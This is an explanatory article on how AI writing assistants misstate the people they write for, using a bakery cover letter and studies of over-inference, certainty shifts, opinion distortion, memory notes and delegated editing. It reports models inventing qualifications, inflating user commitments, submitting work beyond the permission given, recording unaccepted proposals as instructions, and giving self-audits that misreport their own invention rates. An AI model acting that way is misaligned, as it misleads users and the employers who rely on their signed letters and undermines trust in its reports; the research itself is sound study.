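# Grounding a language model's writing in what the user said

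## What it means to ground a text in what the user said

A text about a person is grounded when everything it states about that person rests on something the person has said. Grounding matters whenever one party writes for another, and AI assistants have made this common. People ask them for cover letters, résumés, complaints and dating profiles, then send the result under their own names. These assistants use language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The model usually has no information about the user beyond what the user has typed, but its drafts can still contain a qualification, a level of skill or a promise that the user never mentioned.

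### A letter from eight facts

Suppose an applicant asks an assistant for a cover letter and supplies eight facts. They are a part-time bookkeeper at a bakery, where they have worked for two years. They know basic QuickBooks (an accounting program), helped prepare the annual audit, and are studying for an accounting certificate. They can start in March and want day shifts.

The draft reads well, but it describes the applicant as a "certified accountant" who "led the annual audit" and is "proficient in QuickBooks". The applicant wrote none of this, though each phrase clearly comes from something they did write. They said they were studying for a certificate and had helped with the audit, but the draft says they hold the certificate and led the audit. An applicant in a hurry could easily miss these changes because the letter covers the right topics.

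Such errors are less surprising given roughly how the model works. The model takes the text so far, which starts as the user's request and any instructions from the developer, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the letter is complete. The probabilities depend on the request, which is why the letter mentions a bakery. They also depend on the large body of text from which the model learned, where people who apply for accounting jobs tend to be described as certified and proficient in various skills. Each probability combines both influences, and nothing in the procedure requires a claim about the applicant to come from what the applicant said.

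The fluency of a sentence is therefore no evidence that the user said what it claims. A model writes "Proficient in QuickBooks" fluently because so many people have written it about themselves. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), a paper on making models keep to supplied text, describes the general problem that this text may conflict with what the model learned in training.

### Claims and their support

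To check a draft, a reader has to split it into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that the reader can mark as supported or unsupported by itself. "As a certified accountant with two years at a bakery, I led the annual audit" contains at least three claims: that the applicant is certified, spent two years at a bakery and led the audit. The applicant supplied only the two years, so a single verdict on the whole sentence wouldn't show which claims are supported.

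Extracting claims from a text can distort them. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, point out that extraction must preserve how certain the writer was, since "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. The same applies to any qualifier, a word that limits a claim, such as "basic", "part-time" or "helped with". A checker who shortens "helped prepare the annual audit" to "audit experience" will miss the exaggeration in "led the annual audit".

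Supplied information is everything relevant to the request that the user has stated or handed over, in this conversation or an earlier one. It includes the eight facts, and would also include an old résumé the applicant attached or a remark the applicant made last month. It doesn't include the assistant's own output, so if "certified accountant" appeared in a first draft and the applicant made no comment, the applicant still has not supplied that detail.

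A claim is grounded if the supplied information contains or directly supports it. A claim about the user that fails this test is unsupported, even if it is true.

Claims about a user range from restatement to invention. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave models three facts about a user and sorted the claims in the resulting texts into four classes. In the bakery letter, "I have two years' experience at a bakery" would be Grounded. "I am used to working with figures" would be Reasonable, since it takes a single step of common sense from bookkeeping. "I am happy with early starts" would be a Stereotype, since it rests on an expectation about bakery workers rather than evidence about this one. "I supervise a staff of twelve" would be Fabricated. Sun and colleagues accept Grounded and Reasonable claims and count the rest as over-inference, which means stating guesses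 about a user as if they were known. According to them, models most often go wrong at the border between Reasonable and Stereotype. Where to draw the line is partly a product decision, and a letter that somebody signs seems to need a stricter one than a list of gift ideas.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement between a text and the source it should be based on, while factuality is agreement between a text and the world, whatever the source contains. A text that has one usually has the other, but a claim can be true without being faithful. Suppose the applicant also runs the bakery's payroll but never mentioned it, and the draft includes "I also handle payroll". The claim is true only by luck, because the model had no support for it and could have written the same sentence for someone who had never handled payroll. The applicant may also have had a reason for leaving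 it out.

Sun and colleagues built this case into their scoring. Each of their 150 invented users has a profile of 15 attributes, but the models see only the three revealed facts. A claim that those facts don't support counts against the model even if it matches the hidden profile, since a real assistant has no such profile to consult. Conversely, if the applicant says "two years" when it was really eighteen months, a letter that repeats the figure is false but still faithful to what the applicant said, and the error is the applicant's.

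Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They write R ⊨ c when the reference R gives sufficient evidence for the claim c.

- Under the faithfulness rule, a text fails if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- Under the factual-correctness rule, a text fails only if R contradicts one of its claims (R ⊨ ¬c), or if a specific, checkable claim in it is untrue.

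Both rules accept a correct answer with nothing added, and both reject an answer that contradicts the reference or adds a false detail. They differ on a correct answer with a true addition that the reference lacks, as in the payroll sentence. Valjakka and colleagues studied general-knowledge questions with short reference answers, where they think the faithfulness rule penalises good elaboration. They exempt tasks that rest on given evidence, such as summarising a document, and a letter built from the user's own facts belongs with those. The factual-correctness rule is also harder to apply to such a letter, because someone must be able to find out whether each claim is true, and an encyclopaedia that lists a country's capital won't list who led a bakery's audit.

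Many researchers cause confusion by using the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. Liu and colleagues trace the term to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Later authors extended it to false statements in general. In their example, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation would call that an error, but a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues would require evaluators to state what counts as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For the cover letter, the applicant's statements take precedence over anything the model learned in training.

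Liu and colleagues propose counting a claim as a hallucination only when the reference makes it false, and marking a claim that nobody can evaluate as "unknown". Under this rule, "I also handle payroll" is unknown given the eight facts. But a person who signs the letter asserts that claim, so "unknown" has to count as unsupported when a model writes in a user's name.

Marking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. Sun and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each claim in one of the four classes. To test the judge, they had a human annotator label 400 of the claims without seeing its answers. The annotator and the judge chose the same class for 89.8% of these claims and agreed on whether a claim was acceptable for 95.0%. A judge's verdicts also depend on the rule in its instructions. Valjakka and colleagues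 tested seven judges on 900 question-and-answer pairs that people had labelled for factual correctness. In most pairings of a judge with an answering model, agreement with the human labels rose when the researchers prompted the judge to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness. Checking letters carries the risk of the opposite mismatch, because a judge prompted to look for falsehoods may accept the payroll sentence.

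### Facts, wishes and permissions

Besides getting facts about the applicant wrong, a letter can misstate what they want or think, or commit them to something they never agreed to. "I am flexible about hours" misrepresents someone who wants day shifts. "I will start on 1 March" is a promise, when the applicant may only have said they were available then. An assistant that submits the application when the applicant asked only for a draft has exceeded its permission, even if the letter is accurate.

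Preferences and permissions call for different evidence. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a preference never amounts to permission: disliking sales pitches is not the same as telling an assistant to turn them away. People can also accept an arrangement for one purpose without having any general preference for it. Permission depends on who proposed the arrangement, whether the user accepted or revised it, and where it applies.

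Developers want their models to look past the literal request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, makes "faithfulness to human intent" one of five core values for the company's models, on the grounds that instructions cannot cover every situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the guidance explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. Faithfulness to intent can conflict with faithfulness to a source. Writing "certified accountant" would serve the applicant's intent to impress, but it would not be faithful to what the applicant said.

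Assistant memory consists of notes about a user that a system writes, stores and feeds back to the model in later conversations. Chen and colleagues divide the process into three steps. The system writes notes from a conversation, it retrieves some of them when a later request comes in, and the model then determines what to do with the notes in its input. Mem0, one of the systems they tested, extracts the important facts from each new exchange and uses them to add, update or delete stored entries. The model may therefore have only the note, without the conversation it came from.

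In their leading example, an assistant offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking first. The user agrees in one version and changes the subject in the other, which leaves an unacknowledged proposal, one the user has neither accepted nor rejected. If the stored note in both versions is "decline sales pitches", the assistant will refuse the next pitch in both, though only one user agreed to that. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents seldom distinguished the two cases. A system can preserve the difference only if it stores provenance, a record of where information came from, who said it and when.

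### Two senses of "grounding"

The word "grounding" has two meanings, and the cover letter involves both. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) observed in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that researchers who build language software use it for any linking of text to data, or to something outside text such as an image. A claim based on the applicant's facts is grounded in this sense. Cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two people establish the shared information they need to communicate.

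*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) gives an influential account of how people add to a conversation. Each contribution has two phases. In the presentation phase the speaker offers an utterance, and in the acceptance phase the listener gives evidence of having understood it, so uttering the right sentence is not enough by itself. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, a standard that Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion.

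Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate this with a recorded conversation. A man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and after he says yes, she answers that they don't. By their analysis, he had not managed to ask his question until she showed she had understood it. People ordinarily look for positive evidence of understanding, they say, such as a nod, a "yeah" or a fitting answer. People who relied on a listener's failure to object would often take things as settled with little justification.

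In this theory, "acceptance" of what someone said means accepting it as understood, not consenting to it. A user may understand an offer to decline sales pitches and still not want it. Chen and colleagues build on Clark's work, but they require agreement as well as understanding before an arrangement can authorise an action.

Chandu and colleagues relate the two meanings by distinguishing static from dynamic grounding. In static grounding, the system treats the data as given and correct and only has to link its answer to that data, as when someone asks for a weather report. In dynamic grounding, the system and the user first work out what they share through questions, clarifications and confirmations, and then the system answers. They think researchers should prioritize dynamic grounding, because outside the laboratory the common ground often does not exist beforehand.

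The letter partly supports them. Linking each sentence to the eight facts would remove "led the annual audit". But the assistant would still have to ask what "helped prepare" meant, which might be anything from collecting receipts to drawing up the accounts. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) uses the term "common-ground overestimation" for proceeding as though such knowledge were already shared.

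### Who is harmed

A writer has little chance to correct a misunderstanding after sending a letter. Clark and Brennan compare media by what they allow people to do. People talking face to face can interrupt and correct each other at once. Letters and email allow neither, but unlike in conversation, the writer can revise in private before sending, and the reader can return to the words later or show them to someone else. The easiest time for the applicant to correct "certified accountant" is therefore before sending the letter, because afterwards the phrase is in an employer's files.

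The employer will treat the letter as the applicant's own statement. Clark and Schaefer note that in conversation, the contributor is responsible for an utterance. Signing a letter makes the applicant responsible for it in the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it. An interviewer may ask about the audit that the letter says the applicant led. The applicant must then either retract the claim or defend something they never said, and if they get the job, they may have to do work they aren't trained for.

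The reader is harmed too, since an employer who relies on the letter may hire a student in the belief that they are a certified accountant. The harm also extends beyond that one job. Tilo (2026), in *Fabricated and misleading jobseeker info is eroding HR confidence*, reported that false information from applicants is eroding hiring staff's trust, and that employers need stronger ways to verify what they receive. Applicants whose letters were accurate will have to go through those checks too.

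## How assistants misstate the people they write for

The mistakes in the bakery letter fall into a few recurring kinds, and a reviewer who knows them can check for each one. The examples below are about the same applicant.

### Seven kinds of error

| Error | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "I cut invoicing errors by 30%." | A figure, name or achievement matches nothing the user supplied. |
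| Dropped or inflated qualifier | "Basic QuickBooks" becomes "QuickBooks". | A limiting word is missing, or a stronger word has replaced the user's. |
| Blending of two parts of a life | "Through my certificate course, I helped prepare the bakery's audit." | One sentence joins two facts with a link the user never gave. |
| Omission | The letter never mentions day shifts. | A supplied fact has no counterpart in the draft. |
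| Changed stance or commitment | "I could start in March" becomes "I will start in March". | A verb of wanting, promising or concluding differs from the user's. |
| Proposal recorded as an instruction | The assistant suggests a friendlier tone, the user doesn't reply, and the stored note reads "wants a friendly tone". | The wording first appears in the assistant's message. |
| Old preference applied to a new request | The user once wanted jokes in a birthday message, and the cover letter opens with one. | The detail comes from a request with a different purpose or reader. |

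A reviewer can find most of these errors by checking where each claim in the draft came from. To find omissions, the reviewer has to check whether the user's facts appear in the draft. Omissions can mislead as badly as inventions, since two years of part-time work looks like more without the word "part-time". Blending is easy to miss because each half of the sentence is true. The applicant is taking a course and did help with the audit, but the course didn't lead to the audit. The two errors that involve earlier conversations may not be visible in the draft, so the reviewer needs the record of what each party said. Chen and colleagues studied an offer to decline sales pitches that was recorded as an instruction.

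### How much models invent

Sun and colleagues measured how often models invent details about users with MirageBench, a benchmark built around their 150 fictional users. Fifty users fit a common stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Fifty go against one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and fifty do neither. Each model received three facts about a user and an instruction to be specific and personalised, and did six tasks, from choosing a birthday gift to describing the user's home. Twelve models produced 10,800 responses, from which the judge model extracted 143,616 claims, about 13 per response. The main measure is the over-inference rate, the share of claims classed as Stereotype or Fabricated.

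On average, models over-inferred 41.6% of their claims, with rates from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Another 25.9% of claims restated the user's facts, and about a third were reasonable inferences. Most over-inferred claims were fabrications, which made up 31.1% of all claims, while stereotypes about people in a given job made up 10.5%.

The rate depended heavily on the task:

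| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
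| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

A hobby the user has mentioned can suggest a gift, such as a chalk bag for a rock climber. Three facts about work and hobbies rarely describe the user's home, so models guessed from the user's occupation and described a software engineer's home as a modern, functional apartment. They also invented achievements in recommendation letters, such as mentoring junior colleagues.

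Models over-inferred 44.8% of their claims about users who fit a stereotype and 37.0% about users who went against one. All 12 models showed the gap, which ranged from 4.0 to 10.5 percentage points. Sun and colleagues take it as evidence that stereotypes drive part of the problem. But the rate for the neutral group was 43.9%, almost as high as for the stereotypical group, so the unusual result is the low rate for counter-stereotypical users. The models had only the three facts about these users. An unexpected combination of facts, such as a teacher who knits scarves and lifts 500 pounds, may give a model more to write about.

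Models did far better when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer. They had to list their inferences from the same three facts, mark each item as stated or inferred, and explain it. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. An incorrect inference isn't quite the same as an unsupported one, so the comparison with 41.6% is loose. Still, the gap suggests models can often separate evidence from guesswork but don't do so while writing.

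### What the headline rate shows about ordinary use

The prompts behind the rate of nearly 42% give a model three facts and tell it to be specific, which it can hardly do without going beyond those facts. The prompt for the recommendation letter also includes "Make it convincing." The rate therefore doesn't mean that four in ten statements in an ordinary cover letter are invented. Two of the tasks explicitly ask the model to guess what the user's home looks like or what stresses them, and a guess doesn't mislead the user if the wording makes clear that it is one. Without those two tasks, the rate over all claims falls from 41.8% to about 37%.

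The scoring is also strict. The judge was instructed not to count the user's request as evidence, so if a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they were planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated. Sun and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a real system has no special access to what the user intends, but they accept that it makes the rates for such tasks an upper bound. The rule seems too harsh for a writing assistant, because the request is part of what the user has supplied, and someone who asks for a dating profile has revealed an interest in dating.

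Of the six tasks, the dating profile is closest to the cover letter, since the user will present it as their own words. Its rate was 28.5%. An assistant given a full résumé and told to add nothing would probably do better, but MirageBench tests neither condition. Most of the models date from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

The comparisons are more informative than the overall level of invention. All the models invented details, and they did so most when describing a home, where they had the least information to work with. Some real requests are similar, such as when a user types a line or two and asks for a convincing letter.

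### Checking and remembering their own claims

A low self-reported rate of over-inference is no reason to choose one model over another. After each task, Sun and colleagues asked the model to list its claims and sort them into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported over-inference rate of any model, 13.0%, but the highest rate according to the judge. Kimi K2.5's self-reported rate was 58.2%, while the judge found 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, meaning that models with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher rates according to the judge. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the two rates may be unrelated.

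Self-checks were more useful for comparing responses from a single model than for comparing models. The researchers split each model's responses into a better and a worse half by the judge's rate. They calculated how often the model's own audit would correctly identify the worse response in a pair with one from each half. The models scored between 58% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models probably label their own claims more strictly than others, which would spoil comparisons between models but still let each model rank its own drafts fairly well. A developer could therefore use a model's audit to decide which drafts a person should check first.

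If an assistant stores an unsupported claim, the claim can also outlast the text it appeared in. In a small pilot, 12 models kept profiles of two fictional users and updated them over eight rounds of messages. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and nine of the models added attributes at a nearly constant rate. The prompt encouraged this growth by telling models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them.

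Models seem to have rarely used that exception. Sun and colleagues saw no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in a profile even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. Two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4 nano, dropped 70% to 82% of their entries each round, but they appear to have replaced the whole profile rather than corrected it. Two users are too few to establish how quickly guesses build up in a real product.

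### Changes of meaning in rewriting

When a user supplies a finished text and asks only for a better version, the model's rewrite may change how sure the writer sounds or which side they take. Missing information can't explain these errors, because the model was given every claim.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or adapt single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. A judge model compared each output with its source, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that sounded more certain. Depending on the model and the task, 12.5% to 75.3% of the outputs differed from their source in certainty. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one report, a radiologist listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

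These figures give only a rough idea of what happens to a personal letter. People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, as the researchers found when they checked the judge against 129 human annotators. The radiology reports are the closer comparison because each describes a particular person, and their rates were lower, at 12.5% to 38.3%. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences that had gained certainty rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. A user who repeatedly asks an assistant to polish a draft may run the same risk.

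Instructions helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The share of paraphrased scientific findings that came out more or less certain than their source fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases in certainty no longer outnumbered decreases.

A rewrite can also make a writer sound too cautious. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from 20 computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the papers' claims and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%. But when asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added unsupported qualifications.

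Many of the retractions were justified. Two doctoral students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. Of the 18 changes that both students called retractions, they agreed that 13 were justified and one was unnecessary. The model had often made the text more accurate but less faithful to what the authors said. An assistant could avoid that conflict by flagging claims that look too strong and letting the author decide.

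Some rewrites change the writer's conclusion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. One student had argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, reduced another student's four objections to a clause about the technology being imperfect and needing development and regulation. The expert's comments could call for changes to content, which may explain some of these changes.

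In a separate experiment by the same team, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among people who had it write much of the text than among people without a model. But these participants had chosen to rely on it heavily, so the difference may partly reflect who makes that choice.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found a shift towards stronger opinions in a much larger experiment. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote its own version from the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The writers edited this version until they felt it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't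 know how each text was written rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident.

The two teams' results may differ because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model some indication of the writer's position, whereas someone writing about happiness could ask for an essay without stating one. Readers' impressions also shifted less when the writer supplied more text. Across 20 scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

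The writers edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred them to their own paragraphs in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better. It is therefore reasonable to question whether the change was a distortion, since the experiment compared the AI version with the writer's own paragraph, and an unpractised writer may not express their view well. But most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, and warning them about it didn't lead them to edit more. A user's approval of a draft is therefore weak evidence that it represents them accurately.

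Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference either. Röttger and colleagues had more success when they generated several drafts and used scoring models, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent stance. This cut the added extremity by 54.6%, but it also made the writers seem less confident and clear than the ordinary AI drafts did. The writers preferred the AI text in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

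Assistants can also change the tone and subject matter of what people write. According to *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), model rewrites made people's emails more formal and more empathetic. That may help a curt request succeed, but it could make a customer's complaint sound less annoyed than they intended. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that topics suggested by an AI tended to appear in people's finished essays, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. A user can therefore adopt an assistant's idea in their own words, and a reviewer who looks only for copied wording will miss it.

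### Damage in delegated editing

Errors can accumulate when a user hands over a document and lets the assistant make one change after another. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. They used only reversible tasks, so they didn't need human-written answers for comparison. For example, a model would split a ledger into files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge them back into one.

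A program compares the original document, s, with the version that comes back, ŝ, and gives the pair a score, sim(s, ŝ), between 0 and 1. A perfect round trip scores 1. The program ignores differences that don't affect the meaning, such as writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g. Each test ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits.

By the end, three of the strongest models available at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had degraded an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 models was 50%. About 80% of the damage came from sudden failures, in which a single round trip lost at least 10 points. Other round trips left the document almost intact, so a user who checks the first few edits and finds nothing wrong may trust the assistant too soon. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while stronger models mainly corrupted it, which is probably harder to notice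 because the document keeps its length and shape.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions against treating these figures as a forecast for everyday use. They come from a stress test with little human checking between steps, and commercial products can add verification and specialised tools. But when Laban and colleagues gave four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code, the models' scores fell by a further 6 points on average. Python code survived far better than ordinary prose. A letter is closer to ordinary prose, but would rarely go through 20 large restructurings.

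Newer models may be better at leaving alone the parts of a document they weren't asked to change. *WordEval* (2026), a test of editing in Microsoft Word, analysed 59 incorrect documents that Claude Opus 5 produced. The most common fault was a requested item with the wrong setting. The model changed the wrong part of the document in four cases and made an unrequested change in only one. Many of these faults concerned features such as footnote numbering, so they reveal little about how well models preserve a person's claims.

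### Possible causes

Sun and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps with what they learned in training, that some genres require content the user hasn't supplied, and that longer answers give models more chances to make unsupported claims. The evidence for these explanations is uneven.

The lower rate for counter-stereotypical users fits the idea that models fill gaps from training, but stereotypes made up only about a quarter of all over-inference. Belem and colleagues tested a related idea, that models strengthen claims they agree with. They asked models how far they agreed with each scientific finding and compared the answers with how the models had changed the finding's certainty when rewriting it. They found no meaningful correlation, so agreement doesn't seem to explain the strengthening.

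Genre is a better-supported explanation, at least for changes in certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48.1% of the scientific findings when it paraphrased them, and 74.8% of the same findings when it rewrote them as newspaper copy. News conventions can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of news versions by human writers, although those writers worked under different conditions. For invented facts, the main evidence is the high rate of fabrication in recommendation letters, which is only suggestive because the six tasks in MirageBench differ in more than genre.

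The evidence that length explains over-inference is weak. Sun and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between the two, but they calculated it from the models' self-audits, which their own results show are a poor basis for comparing models. With the judge's figures, the correlation between a model's number of claims and its over-inference rate is about 0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 12 models. GPT-5.4 nano made the fewest claims of any model and still over-inferred 37.6% of them. Belem and colleagues also found that differences in length didn't fully account for the changes in certainty.

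Several of these researchers also suspect that the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers people rate highly, contributes to the problem. If raters favour confident, complete text, models will learn to produce it. The writers in the political experiment did tend to prefer the AI versions. But none of these experiments compared the same model before and after that stage, so they can't show how much it contributes.

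## Choosing whether to infer, ask or leave a gap

Many invented details appear because the request calls for a fact the user hasn't given, and the model writes something plausible instead. Suppose the job advertisement in the bakery example includes a question about payroll experience, but none of the eight facts the applicant gave is about payroll. The assistant has better options than making up an answer.

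### Five options for a missing fact

| Option | What the assistant does about payroll | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Infer and say so | It writes "I have some payroll experience" and tells the applicant that this is a guess. | The guess is probably right, and only the user will rely on the text. |
| Ask | It asks whether the applicant has done any payroll work. | The fact matters, and the user can easily answer. |
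| Insert a marked placeholder | It writes "[your payroll experience, if any]". | The text has several gaps that the user can fill in one go. |
| Write around the gap | It describes the bookkeeping and leaves payroll out. | The text does its job without the fact. |
| Decline that part | It writes the rest and explains why it left the payroll question unanswered. | The answer would be a formal statement, such as a signed declaration. |

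Announcing a guess is only partly safe. When a model drafts a job applicant's letter, its warning appears in the chat, where the employer won't see it. If the applicant copies the text without reading the warning, the employer receives an unsupported claim with no sign that it was a guess. Announced guesses are better suited to a weekend plan, or to choices about length and tone that the user can judge at a glance.

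A placeholder shows in the text itself that information is missing. An applicant who overlooks one will send a letter with square brackets in it, which is embarrassing but doesn't mislead anyone. Writing around the gap takes none of the user's time, but it can hide the gap from them. An applicant who has run payroll for two years but didn't mention it would want to know that the advertisement asked about it, so the assistant should say what it left out.

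The right option also depends on how easily the user can undo a mistake, and mistakes are much harder to undo after the letter is sent. If the assistant can send the letter itself, the user may have no chance to fix a wrong guess, so agents often need confirmation before they act.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines how research agents, AI systems that search for material and write up an answer, respond to incomplete queries. It sorts their responses into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of recognising the problem. Either of the first two can be reasonable, but the third leaves the user unaware that the agent filled a gap.

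Sometimes the user wants the model to invent details. A novelist who needs a cover letter for a character expects the model to make up the career, and a teacher may want a sample letter for a class to criticise. The details in such a text aren't claims about the user, so they don't need support from what the user said. There is a risk that someone will ask for a sample and then adapt it for their own application. Obviously fictional names and a "sample" label reduce that risk. But a request to make a real letter "convincing" concerns its style and doesn't give permission to invent a career.

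### When a question is worth asking

Questions take time, and an assistant that asked about every gap could be slower than writing the letter by hand. A simple rule compares the two costs. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, C the cost of a wrong guess, and q the cost of the question. Guessing costs pC on average, and asking costs q if the answer settles the matter. The assistant should therefore ask when

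pC > q.

Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, and a question takes one minute. Guessing then wastes 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong guess wastes only one minute, the average loss is 0.3 minutes, and the assistant should guess. Asking saves time on average only when the chance of a wrong guess is greater than the time the question takes divided by the time a wrong guess wastes. That threshold is 5% in the first case, so the assistant should ask even if it is fairly confident. It is 100% in the second case, so asking would never save time.

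Weighing costs and benefits before a program takes the initiative has a long history in software design. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, cite work on this by Horvitz from 1999.

The simple rule assumes that the user can answer. If only a fraction a of questions get a useful answer, the assistant still has to guess the rest of the time. The expected loss from asking is then q + (1 − a)pC, so asking is better only when apC > q. In the 20-minute example, where q = 1, asking is still better if half of users can answer (apC = 3), but not if only one in ten can (apC = 0.6).

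Errors that nobody notices make C hard to estimate. An applicant who notices the mistaken "certified accountant" before sending the letter can remove it in a minute. Suppose the same error does harm equivalent to losing 200 minutes once an employer has read it, and that the applicant catches nine such errors in ten. The average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 20.9 minutes, so the error should be counted as about 20 minutes rather than one. Real users may catch fewer, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment left most of the AI versions unedited, although some of those versions may have needed no changes.

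The rule also leaves out harm to other people, such as the employer, unless the designer includes it in C. If C counts only harm to the applicant, a wrong guess in the applicant's favour could count as harmless, and an assistant following the rule would never ask about it. It seems safer to exempt some claims from the calculation. For example, an assistant shouldn't guess at qualifications in a text that somebody else will rely on.

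The rule covers only two of the five options. Filling in a placeholder may take as long as answering a question, but the user can do it when they choose and can read the rest of the letter first. For several small gaps in one document, placeholders may well be better than guessing or asking.

### How often models ask

An assistant can apply the rule only to gaps it recognises, and even then it might not act on them. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, cite research from 2023 which found that ChatGPT often failed to ask about ambiguous queries unless explicitly prompted to. They tested whether models miss the ambiguity or see it and answer anyway. Of their 1,000 factual questions, 575 had more than one plausible interpretation, such as "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on which film version the user means.

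Su and Cardie asked ten models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, and most correctly identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the same models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on up to about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. This may matter for an assistant that receives a long résumé, because plenty of material can make a request look complete when the one necessary fact is missing.

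The gap between recognising an ambiguous question and asking for clarification is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models were worse at recognising unambiguous questions, so some of their success came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers. They propose rewarding clarification instead, much like training a model to abstain when it lacks support.

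In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on work that takes several steps. They took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and made versions in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do) were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models with each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's input and tools, for 20,160 runs in all.

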